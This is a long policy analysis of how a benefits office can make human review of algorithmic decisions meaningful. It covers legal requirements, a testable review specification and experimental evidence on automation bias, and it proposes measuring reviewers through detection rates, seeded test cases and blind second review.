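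The draft's questions on process cover how long reviewers usually have, how many cases they assess a day and whether there is a daily minimum. The draft sets no standard time because the right amount depends on the decision. The questions also cover how often reviewers go against the algorithm, what obstacles they meet and whether they are penalised for it. Poland's job centres show why formal authority is not enough. Staff there could override a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but a handbook told them that the system recorded every change. According to research the draft cites, a trainer who had helped design the tool warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* notes that heavy workloads and unclear guidelines also hindered staff.

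The governance questions are meant to keep responsibility with the organisation. The draft recommends involving reviewers in the design and testing the process with them before launch, to learn how long a review takes and what reviewers do not know. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records respondents' worry that organisations would blame individual reviewers for errors caused by wider choices. Respondents also asked whether a deployer has the power to demand changes from an outside developer whose design restricts what reviewers can do.

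### What the EU AI Act requires of the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly answers that last question by placing duties on the provider. Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables people to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) covers understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitoring it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The provider of the invented office's system might have to disclose that the wage check is unreliable for people who change jobs mid-quarter, and give reviewers a way to see when one employer's file starts producing an unusual number of terminations.

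Under point (b), the people overseeing the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on the system's output, especially when it supplies recommendations for human decisions.

Under point (c), reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.83 might mean that 83% of similar past claims contained an error, or only that this claim ranks above most others. A reviewer who confuses the two will misjudge how strong the case against the claimant is.

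Under point (d), they must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A reviewer in the invented office would therefore need a way to take a claim out of the system and decide it by hand. (Point (e) covers stopping the system altogether.)

All four points concern what people are *able* to do, so a provider could satisfy them while its customers' reviewers still approve every proposal unread. Point (b) is the hardest to test, since someone can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. The British criteria cover what the reviewer does in each case more closely, but include little about how the software must support her. An office needs both kinds of requirement, and it should write the features it needs from the provider into the contract.

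The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. From December 2027, some organisations must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and the Dutch authority has urged them to start preparing now (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*). The assessment must describe the human oversight measures, so a vague review procedure will be a problem before the system is in use.

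New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), which became law in December 2024, included a definition written for state agencies. As first enacted, the act required continuing, meaningful human review when agencies used automated systems to deliver public benefits. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks, limitations and functions, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. This definition resembles the British list but does not cover what evidence reviewers should consider. Lawmakers narrowed the act in early 2025, so the original definition is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to an agency's current duties.

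### A specification for the invented office

The invented office could write these criteria as six clauses. The weak wordings below are typical of policy documents, and almost any practice would satisfy them.

| Clause | Weak wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | "A suitably trained officer reviews the case." | Only a caseworker on the list of authorised reviewers can confirm a termination. To join the list, she must have decided such cases without the system and, within the past 12 months, passed a test on its data sources and known errors. |
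| At what point | "Terminations are subject to human oversight." | The payment system rejects any termination without a reviewer's recorded decision. Until then, no termination letter goes out and payments continue, even if a deadline passes. |
| What she sees first | "The reviewer considers all relevant information." | The file opens on the claimant's evidence. The system's proposal stays hidden until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision. The screen then shows the proposal, the rule behind it, and each figure with its source. |
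| What she may look up | "The reviewer may seek further information where appropriate." | The reviewer can open the original wage records and letters from the same screen, and can contact the claimant or employer. She can hold a case for 10 working days while she waits for a reply. Held cases do not count against her targets. |
| What she may change | "The reviewer can override the system." | The reviewer can continue, reduce or end the payment, change the date, and correct a wrong input, all without a manager's approval. After a correction the system recalculates, and she reviews the new result. |
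| What she writes down | "The reviewer confirms that a review took place." | Whether she accepts or changes the proposal, the record shows her name, both decisions and their times, the documents she opened, and a reason that names the fact and the rule she relied on. |

An assessor can test the timing clause but not the weak wording. She can query how many payments stopped before the reviewer recorded a decision, which should be zero. She can also try to push a termination through a test copy of the system without the reviewer's decision.

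The clause on looking things up would have mattered in Michigan. A reviewer who sees only averaged wages has good reason to agree with the proposal, but dated payslips would show her that the claimant earned nothing during the weeks on benefits. An assessor could give a reviewer a file like this and check whether she can get to the payslips and how long it takes.

The reviewer's power to correct an input is easy to overlook. If the reviewer can only reject the proposal, a wrong wage figure stays in the system and may produce the same proposal next month. Respondents to the Dutch consultation said an interface should include the ability to correct or delete data.

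Reviewers should give reasons when they agree with the system's proposal as well as when they disagree. If only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing might take one click and disagreeing ten minutes of typing. This gives a busy reviewer a reason to agree, and the Polish experience suggests that she may also fear the attention that disagreeing draws. At two minutes each, 8,000 written reasons would take about 267 hours a month. Many will rightly look alike, because 7,520 of the terminations are correct and often rest on the same few rules. Repeated wording alone is therefore weak evidence of careless review.

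An office may choose clauses because they are easy to measure. "Each review lasts at least ten minutes" is testable, but a reviewer can meet it by leaving a file open without reading it. Some of what a good reviewer does is also hard to put into words. The Dutch draft acknowledges that people cannot always explain a judgement as clearly as an algorithm can produce a score. For a benefit termination, though, a reason that names a fact and a rule seems a fair minimum, since the claimant needs one to challenge the decision. A reviewer who only suspects that something is wrong can hold the case and make inquiries. The office should also write down whom she can turn to if she doubts the system itself, as one respondent to the consultation recommended.

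### Reading the file before or after the system's proposal

Hiding the proposal until the reviewer has made a provisional decision protects her from anchoring. It also lets the office compare that decision with the proposal and with her final decision. If she often disagrees at first and then adopts the proposal, it is influencing her, although she may have good reason to change her mind when the system shows her something she missed.

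The main reason to show the reviewer the proposal first is to save time. If the stated ground is that income exceeded the limit in March, she can go straight to the March wages. Without it, she has to read the whole file for anything that might end the claim. If that took five extra minutes a file, reviewing 8,000 files a month would take about 667 more hours. A second reason is the opposite of automation bias. The Dutch draft warns of "algorithmic aversion", in which people trust a system less than its accuracy deserves, and a reviewer who has already committed herself to a view may defend it against a correct proposal.

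The draft suggests having reviewers decide several cases, though not every case, before they see any output, to test whether they have enough room for judgement. The specification above is stricter because a wrong termination can leave someone without income. An office that does not have the extra hours could hide the proposal only for questions of judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, and for a random tenth of the remaining files. A simple check of one figure against one limit leaves the reviewer less to judge independently. Even if the sample were a tenth of all 8,000 files, it would add only about 67 hours.

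### One reviewer or two

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. Suppose, for illustration, that the first catches 60% of the invented office's 480 wrong terminations, or 288, and misses 192. If a second reviewer independently catches 60% of those 192, about 77 remain. The office would need someone to reread roughly 7,700 files to get this result.

The calculation depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. If both look at the same misread wage file, the second will probably make the same mistake as the first. Each may also read less carefully, the first because someone else will check the case and the second because a colleague has already approved it. Two people with different knowledge could be more useful than two with the same training. The Dutch draft describes a team in which caseworkers decide the substance of a case and colleagues with technical expertise evaluate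 the algorithm. It adds that sharing decisions can reduce the mental strain of the work.

If an office required a second signature only when the first reviewer wanted to reject the system's proposal, the second reviewer would recheck the 288 errors already caught and none of the 192 that got through. The rule would add little work, since few cases qualify, but it would make disagreeing with the system slower and more conspicuous than agreeing with it.

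For most terminations, giving one reviewer enough time and access to the original evidence is probably a better use of resources than adding a second reviewer. A second could then read a defined group of the proposals the first accepted, such as those where the claimant never replied. In Michigan, claimants who didn't reply were found to have committed fraud by default, and some may not have received the questionnaire. The second reviewer should not see the first one's conclusion until she has reached her own, and the specification should name who decides if they disagree.

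### Reviewing every case or only adverse ones

If caseworkers' time is short, it makes sense for them to review the decisions that can hurt someone. A claimant whose application the system approves in full, on time and for the right amount gains little from waiting for a caseworker to agree. Reviewing only adverse decisions lets the office pay straightforward claims quickly.

In the UK, approving a benefit has a legal effect just as refusing one does, so the office would have to apply the safeguards of Article 22C to every approval that no one had meaningfully reviewed.

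The office also needs a definition of "adverse" that a program can apply. A system might award $200 a week to a claimant entitled to $260 and label the result "approved". The specification should treat any award below the amount claimed, or below the previous payment, as adverse. This definition still misses overpayments, which can harm the claimant if the office later demands the money back.

A workable compromise is to review every adverse proposal before it takes effect, along with a random sample of claims that the system would leave alone. The Dutch draft suggests such a mixture for cases selected for further review, so that reviewers cannot blindly trust the selection. If the invented office added 400 of these claims a month, its reviewers would read 8,400 files instead of 8,000. The sample also makes hiding the proposal from the reviewer more effective. If the queue contained only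 proposed terminations, she would know what the system proposed before she opened the file. With 400 other claims mixed in, she could not be certain, although 95% of the files would still be proposed terminations. She should normally check the sampled claims using records the office already holds, because those claimants have done nothing to prompt a request for more evidence.

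## What studies show about officials who review algorithmic output

A benefits office can require human review in its procedure and still have reviewers who miss most errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that governments rarely check whether such oversight works. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee these algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress officials' discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None of the 41 required an agency to test how well people could oversee its system before launching it.

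Most of the research Green examined suggested that people review algorithmic output badly. They accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

Green argued that a rule requiring human review does harm of its own if reviewers cannot do the job, because it makes a poor system look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for errors onto whoever signed the decision. For example, when Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though the system was wrong 96% of the time by the chief's own account.

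Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would run experiments, usually with members of the public first and then with the officials who will use the system. It could proceed only if the results suggested that people could oversee the algorithm and would make better decisions with it. It would also have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Until then, Green would have everyone assume that the oversight does not work.

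It seems right to put the burden of proof on the agency, which, unlike a claimant, can run such a test. The invented office could give its caseworkers a few hundred old files, some with known errors, and compare their decisions with and without the system's proposals. Green does not say how large an improvement is enough, leaving that to the context. The case for the proposal also depends on how poorly reviewers perform, and the evidence on that is more mixed than Green's summary suggests.

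### An experiment with risk scores

Some of the evidence came from Green's own work. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen recruited American online workers in 2019. Of these, 1,156 estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial, and another 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew, and most saw a statistical risk score.

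Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared distance between the prediction and what happened. Someone who gave a 30% risk to a defendant who then caused no trouble scored 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. If the defendant missed court, the same prediction scored 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The averages were:

| Who made the prediction | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person who saw the risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
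| Person who predicted first, then saw the score and predicted again | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Person who saw the score and learned the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Risk score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People were more accurate with the score than without it, but less accurate than the score alone. In the pretrial task, people who saw the score from the start closed 46% of the gap between unaided people and the score, while those who made their own prediction before seeing it closed 60%. This gives some support to hiding a system's proposal until the reviewer has formed a provisional view, although the improvement was small.

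The participants were poor at judging when to trust the score. Their ratings of its accuracy never rose with its actual accuracy, however the researchers presented it. Green and Chen also tested whether participants relied more on the score in the cases where it did better. They did so in only one of the ten combinations of five presentations and two tasks, and in three they relied on it less in those cases.

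Race also affected how people used the score. When the score was higher than people tended to estimate on their own, participants moved their predictions halfway towards it for Black defendants but only 12% of the way for white defendants. Making a prediction before seeing the score cut that difference from 38 percentage points to 7. This step did not help participants tell a good score from a bad one, so an office that adopts it should not expect it to solve the problem of missed errors.

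The participants were members of the public, not judges or loan officers. They had no useful information beyond the model's inputs, because the case descriptions added only race and gender, and only in the pretrial task. A reviewer in the invented office can catch a wrong wage figure by opening a payslip and seeing that the claimant earned nothing in March, but no similar document can show that a 30% risk is wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about officials who second-guess a risk score than about those who check a fact.

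### Advice that fits what people already think

Experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert, as automation bias would imply. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They did not defer more to the algorithm. They were, however, more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype, called selective adherence, was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

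The researchers later repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. The Netherlands had just been through its childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory risk model, so these officials may have been unusually alert to the danger. And because the design compares trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, people who trust both equally may still be trusting both too much.

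Dutch police officers behaved similarly when they used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to patrol. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that they trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, whether or not the system gave an explanation. Officers like these may well catch a recommendation that seems odd to them, but they are much less likely to catch one that matches their own mistake. A fair system will also do little to correct an officer's unfair judgments.

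*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments with professionals, which the researchers ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, according to the Commission's summary. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. The paper reports that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The experiment concerned hiring and lending, so its results may not carry over fully to decisions about benefits.

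These professionals went against the AI almost half the time, but their disagreement had little to do with whether it was discriminating, so it did not prevent the discrimination. An inspector who looked only at their override rate would have been wrongly reassured. The fair AI led to choices with less gender bias, though the participants' own biases still showed. In interviews they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override. Reviewers in a benefits office will also know their employer's interests, such as savings targets.

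Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington found much greater deference when they simulated biased advice from a language model. They asked 528 people to pick three of five job candidates to interview. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that four of the five were equally qualified, and that names and affiliations signalled their race. When the advice was severely biased, participants followed it up to 90% of the time. The headline of Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026) gives that figure without noting that it is the top of the range.

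The design helps to explain the number. With four equally good candidates and three places, no single choice is a mistake. The bias shows only when someone counts the choices across many vacancies. A reviewer of benefit claims has the same difficulty if a system proposes slightly more investigations of one ethnic group and each one is defensible. The office can't reasonably expect her to notice this from her own files, so it has to look for the bias in the combined records.

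Human involvement can also make outcomes fairer. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that recruiters produced lists of candidates with a fairer gender balance than an AI did alone, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer still. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the AI's suggestions, then searched for more candidates themselves. These recruiters could add people the AI had left out, which a reviewer who can only accept or reject a proposal cannot do.

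### Job centres, a child-abuse hotline and bail courts

Experiments leave out colleagues, targets and supervisors, which can all affect how officials behave. Clerks in Poland's job centres overrode the profiling algorithm for fewer than one in 100 unemployed people. One explanation is the handbook and the trainer's warning described in the previous section. A low override rate alone does not prove that clerks missed errors, but the system sorted people by their answers to a short standard interview, and it seems unlikely that this placed more than 99% of them correctly.

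Allegheny County in Pennsylvania provides better evidence, because a fault there created something close to a natural experiment. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. A call screener sees the score and decides whether to open an investigation. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and showed screeners the wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

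The screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Green accepts this result and briefly mentions that the county's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. It is the most encouraging finding in the field, but it does not mean that the screeners caught every wrong score. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment could not reliably respond to right and wrong scores differently in this way.

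Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same hotline over four years. They calculated that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, which it never did, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, the screeners described weighing the whole situation and allowing for information the tool did not have. A smaller gap does not show which individual decisions were right, because a screener could narrow it by leaving some children in danger.

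The screeners probably did better than the online workers because they had heard the allegation itself, which the score did not take into account. The Dutch regulator's question about whether a reviewer knows more than the algorithm therefore looks like one of the most useful in its guidance.

Bail judges also have information that a risk score lacks, such as how a defendant behaves in court, but many of them seem to use it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges' overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations. Because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back for trial, the study compared more and less lenient judges who handled similar defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better, and they appeared to make more use of relevant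 information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking but uninformative details.

Other American evidence suggests that judges' overrides are often harmful. Several courts introduced risk scores hoping to detain fewer people, but judges frequently overrode recommendations to release. Green and Chen note that judges in Kentucky and Virginia relied on the scores less over time, and that any significant rise in release rates was brief.

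*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment at first bail hearings. The tool scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or for release on a signed promise. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the scores and recommendation. Seeing them did not make the judges' decisions measurably more accurate, and the recommendations on their own generally did worse than the judges.

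Judges' overrides mostly made matters worse in one study, but judges did better than the tool in the other. The courts, tools and methods differed, so each result could be right for its own setting. An agency can't assume that findings about reviewers elsewhere apply to its own, which is a good reason for Green's proposal that each agency test its own reviewers.

### Too much deference and too much distrust

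The Polish clerks and the American judges point to opposite ways in which review can fail. A reviewer who defers too much lets the system's errors through. One who distrusts it too much replaces correct outputs with her own mistakes. Because 7,520 of the invented office's 8,000 monthly proposals are right, even a small tendency to reject right ones affects many cases. Suppose the office employed one of three groups of reviewers:

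| Reviewers | Wrong proposals caught | Right proposals rejected | Wrong outcomes that remain | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 10% (48) | None | 432 | 0.6% |
| Distrustful | 60% (288) | 10% (752) | 944 | 13% |
| Discerning | 60% (288) | 1% (75) | 267 | 4.5% |

The distrustful reviewers catch six times as many errors as the deferential ones, but their review leads to almost twice as many wrong outcomes as there were without any review. The deferential group wrongly cuts off 432 people. The distrustful group wrongly cuts off 192, but lets 752 keep a payment they should have lost. These two kinds of error do not matter equally. Many governments would rather overpay for a month than leave a household without rent money, though the office may later demand the overpayment back. An office should decide how it weighs these errors before it judges its reviewers.

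Ordering reviewers to disagree more often does not help. If the office set a target of 6%, the true share of wrong proposals, a reviewer could meet it by rejecting files at random. Over a month, she and her colleagues would catch about 29 of the 480 errors and reject about 451 correct terminations. Green criticises European guidance for treating frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing. If an agency distrusts an algorithm enough to want regular overrides, Green argues, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

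Deference can be a reasonable response to a system that is usually right. A reviewer in the invented office who reads 20 files will find about one error, and after several uneventful days she may read less carefully. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people can therefore make worse decisions with a more accurate AI. In a field experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed nearly 8,000 résumés with AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the résumés less accurately than those with the weaker one.

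A more accurate system can still be the better choice, even if its reviewers become less attentive. If the invented office cut its error rate from 6% to 1%, only 80 of its 8,000 proposals would be wrong. Even if reviewers approved all 80, fewer people would wrongly lose their benefits than at the 6% rate, where reviewers who catch 60% of the 480 errors miss 192. But an office whose reviewers had stopped reading would lose its protection against a sudden fault. If an employer's wage file went wrong one month, the reviewers would approve the results.

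Distrust often follows a visible mistake. Research that Green and Chen cite found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. A caseworker who once saw the system misread a date of birth may discount its correct wage calculations for months. The same caseworker can also trust the system too much in one case and too little in another, as in selective adherence. An office-wide average can therefore look acceptable while one group of claimants gets worse treatment.

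A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than 100 studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and that the losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone. This is a demanding comparison. Green and Chen's participants improved with the score's help and would still count as a loss, because the score alone did better. An agency may also have legal reasons to keep a person in charge. But the finding undercuts the common assumption that the person and the system will make up for each other's weaknesses.

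### When checking an analysis means redoing it

Most of these studies concern scores or simple recommendations. Public bodies now also use general-purpose AI, such as large language models, to read case files and write assessments. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use policing as an example to argue that human review cannot work the same way for these systems.

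The argument begins with how people oversee a narrow tool, one built for a single task. The tool returns a score, and its developers have measured how often it is wrong. An officer contributes something different by asking whether the score makes sense given what else she knows, rather than checking how the tool works.

A language model that reads a file and writes an assessment does the officer's own work. To find an error in the assessment, she must either already know the correct analysis, in which case she did not need the model, or work it out from the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save her. Relins and Birks conclude that a public body cannot have both the full savings from automation and the full protection of review. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until research shows how it behaves in particular tasks.

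They add that a well-written assessment is hard to resist because it reads like a colleague's considered view, whereas a score looks like something to evaluate. They cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The experimenters were deliberately trying to increase persuasion, which a benefits office would have no reason to do, so the result is only indirect evidence about case summaries.

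For many tasks, checking a model's output takes less work than producing it, contrary to what the argument assumes. Suppose a caseworker has already decided to end a claim because the claimant's income exceeded the limit in March, and a model drafts the letter. She knows what the letter should contain and can check it in a minute, so the model still saves her the typing. Sums are also easy to check, as are statements that link to their source. If a summary gives March earnings of $1,900 and links to the payslip, she can open the payslip to check the figure.

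A reviewer cannot tell whether a summary left something out by checking that each sentence in it is true. A letter from the claimant's doctor on page 31 of the file may explain why the claimant missed an appointment, and a summary that ignores the letter can still be true in every sentence. To find the omission, the reviewer has to read page 31, but she does not know in advance which page matters.

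Suppose a file in the invented office takes 25 minutes to read, and checking the six facts in its linked summary takes 3 minutes. Reading all 8,000 files in full would take about 3,333 hours a month, and checking only the linked facts would take 400. The quick check would catch invented or misread facts but almost no omissions. If reviewers also read a random tenth of the files in full, the total would rise to about 733 hours. The office could then estimate how often the summaries leave out something important, though this would not protect the claimants in the other nine tenths from such omissions.

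Programmers can run automatic tests on code in seconds, but the tests cover only what someone thought to test. Relins and Birks cite research from 2025 in which code written by AI models passed its tests but was frequently still unfit for use. A benefits office would have the same problem if it automatically checked that each draft decision cited a rule and a figure, because a decision can cite a real rule and a correct figure but still apply the wrong rule.

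The line between narrow and general-purpose systems is also less sharp than claimed. MiDAS was a narrow program, yet an investigator could verify its averaged wages only by recalculating the claimant's earnings. How hard a system is to review depends on what it gives the reviewer as well as on its technology.

An office that uses a language model can therefore limit it to work that staff can easily check, such as finding the payslips for the disputed weeks and listing them with links. But no single record shows whether a claimant had good reason to leave her job, so a reviewer who wants to check the model's answer to that question has to read the file and decide for herself.

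## Staffing and testing the review

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites UK government research in which 84% of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures describe how much checking organisations say they do, not how many errors their reviewers miss. To measure missed errors, an office has to test its reviewers on cases whose right answers it knows or can establish.

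Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm from a system less likely and less severe. At the least demanding level, handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires her also to spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy is harder still. She must correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, well enough that she and the system do better together than either would alone. A benefits office that relies on reviewers to stop wrong terminations needs at least error detection. It should also measure how many correct decisions its reviewers overturn.

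### Three rates

An office needs three figures to describe its reviewers' work:

- **Detection rate** = wrong outputs that reviewers catch ÷ all wrong outputs
- **Wrongful-override rate** = right outputs that reviewers change ÷ all right outputs
- **Override rate** = all outputs that reviewers change ÷ all outputs

The override rate is the easiest to collect, since the software can count changes without anyone knowing which were right. It is also the least informative. Suppose two teams each review a month of the invented office's 8,000 proposed terminations, of which 480 are wrong and 7,520 are right:

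| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught | 240 (50%) | 96 (20%) |
| Right proposals overridden | 75 (1%) | 226 (3%) |
| All proposals changed | 315 (3.9%) | 322 (4.0%) |
| Wrong proposals missed | 240 | 384 |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 315 | 610 |

Team B misses 144 more errors than the other team, and its review leaves more wrong outcomes than the 480 there would have been without review. A manager who saw only the override rates would think the teams equally good.

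When few outputs are wrong, the override rate depends more on how often reviewers override correct outputs than on how often they catch wrong ones. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *D* the detection rate and *W* the wrongful-override rate, the override rate is *pD* + (1 − *p*)*W*. With *p* at 6%, raising *W* by one percentage point raises the override rate by 0.94 points, while raising *D* by one point raises it by only 0.06.

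One easy improvement is to recheck a sample of the overrides. About 76% of Team A's are right, against 30% of Team B's, so 50 from each team would probably show the difference. But a team that overrode only the five most obvious errors each month would score 100% and still miss the other 475. To estimate the detection rate, the office also has to check what reviewers accepted.

### Seeded test cases

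A seeded test case is a case with a known error that the office places among a reviewer's ordinary work to see whether she catches it. To make one, experienced staff take a closed file, establish the right outcome from the original evidence, and attach a wrong proposal of the kind the system produces. The proposal might rely on averaged wages that the payslips contradict, or on a missed appointment that a doctor's letter on page 31 explains.

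Before launch, the office should run a set of seeded cases, mixed with files whose proposals are correct, in a test copy of the software with the real screens and time limits. If a fifth of the files contain errors, reviewers will probably be more suspicious than at the usual 6%, so the test is likely to overstate how well they catch errors. After launch, the office can add 60 seeded cases a month to the queue, which would make up less than 1% of it.

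Suppose reviewers catch 30 of the 60. The estimated detection rate is 50%, but another 60 cases could give a different number. The usual quick formula for a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(*D*(1 − *D*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of test cases. It gives 37% to 63% here, while the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives about 38% to 62%. For the 480 real errors, that range means reviewers could be missing about 180 to 300 people a month.

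Sixty cases per team are enough to distinguish teams as different as A and B, because a team that caught 12 of 60 would have an interval of 12% to 32%. They are too few to judge individual reviewers, because 60 cases divided among 23 reviewers is fewer than three each. Even after a year, a reviewer who scored 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

The office should set its pass mark before it sees any results, and the mark should allow for chance. For good evidence that reviewers catch at least half the errors, they would have to catch 38 out of 60 rather than 30, because 38 puts the bottom of the confidence interval just above 50%.

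Seeded cases are much less useful for measuring wrongful overrides. If reviewers changed none of 60 correct proposals, the true rate could still be nearly 5%, so the office could not use the test to distinguish Team A's 1% from Team B's 3%. The interval also accounts only for chance variation. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated catch rate will be too high however many cases the office uses. Staff can also seed only the kinds of error they already know about.

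### Telling staff, and protecting claimants

The office would do better to tell reviewers that test cases exist, roughly how many there are and what happens to the results, without revealing which cases they are. Secret tests could show how reviewers behave when they think nobody is watching, but reviewers talk, and someone will eventually recognise a test case. Reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully. If they do, their scores will be a poor guide to how they worked before the tests began, but claimants will benefit for as long as the tests continue. The Dutch draft guidance from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests building control questions into the work to stop it from becoming routine.

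Agencies should use test results first to fix the review process. A reviewer who expects discipline for each missed test case can protect herself by rejecting anything that looks odd. Her detection rate would rise, but she would also wrongly override more decisions.

A test case must never stop anyone's payments, so staff should never insert an error into a live claimant's file. They should instead invent claimants by combining several closed files and changing the identifying details, and give them claim numbers that the payment and letter systems reject. Under the specification set out earlier, a reviewer can contact the claimant or employer, so each test case needs telephone numbers and addresses that reach a colleague playing the part. Before the first test, someone should submit a test termination to the payment system and confirm that the system rejects it. At the end of each day, staff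 should check that the number of test cases removed from the queue matches the number that reviewers completed.

### Blind second review and appeal outcomes

In a blind second review, the office draws a random sample of real cases, and a second reviewer decides each one from the evidence without seeing the system's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. A senior caseworker settles any disagreement. The sample should come mostly from proposals that the first reviewer accepted, since that is where the missed errors are. If the second review happens before the office stops a payment, it also keeps people from losing payments because of the errors it finds.

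This method can find errors that nobody thought to seed, but it needs many cases. About 3.1% of Team A's accepted proposals contain errors, compared with about 5% of Team B's. In a sample of 200 from each team, the office would expect to find about six errors for Team A and ten for Team B, and Team A could easily show more errors than Team B by chance. Checking 2,400 cases from each team over a year would show the difference fairly clearly, and would take about 800 hours per team at 20 minutes a case. The second reviewer can make the same mistake as the first, so for some of the sample the office should obtain fresh evidence, such as a payslip directly from the employer.

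The office can also link each successful appeal to the record of the original review and count how often the reviewer had accepted the wrong proposal. These errors harmed someone, so each deserves individual study. But the count is a poor measure of the detection rate, because many people never appeal, as in Michigan, and some appeals succeed on evidence the reviewer could not have obtained. Wrongful overrides also rarely appear in it, since few people appeal against keeping their benefit.

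### How many reviewers

Reviewing 8,000 cases a month at 20 minutes each takes about 2,667 hours. A full-time reviewer might have 120 hours a month for cases after leave, training and meetings, so the office needs 23 reviewers. At 3 minutes a case, the work takes 400 hours and needs 4 reviewers. Three minutes may be enough to check the linked facts in a summary, but not to read the file behind it.

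The tests add little work. Each month, 60 seeded cases take 20 hours and 200 blind second reviews take 67, which 23 reviewers can just fit in alongside their regular reviews. If the office also mixes in 400 claims the system would have left alone, as suggested earlier, it needs 25 reviewers.

Twenty minutes is an average, and reviewers should spend more time on harder cases. The office could allow 8 minutes for each of 5,000 cases that turn on one figure and one limit, and 40 minutes for each of 3,000 that need judgement, for the same total. It should set these times by testing. If reviewers caught 20% of seeded errors in 3 minutes and 50% in 20 minutes, the longer review would stop 144 more wrong terminations a month for 2,267 more hours, or about 16 hours of work for each household that keeps its income. Managers may find that too much work, but they should use this figure to decide, because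 otherwise they may make the decision by accident when they set a target for cases closed per day.

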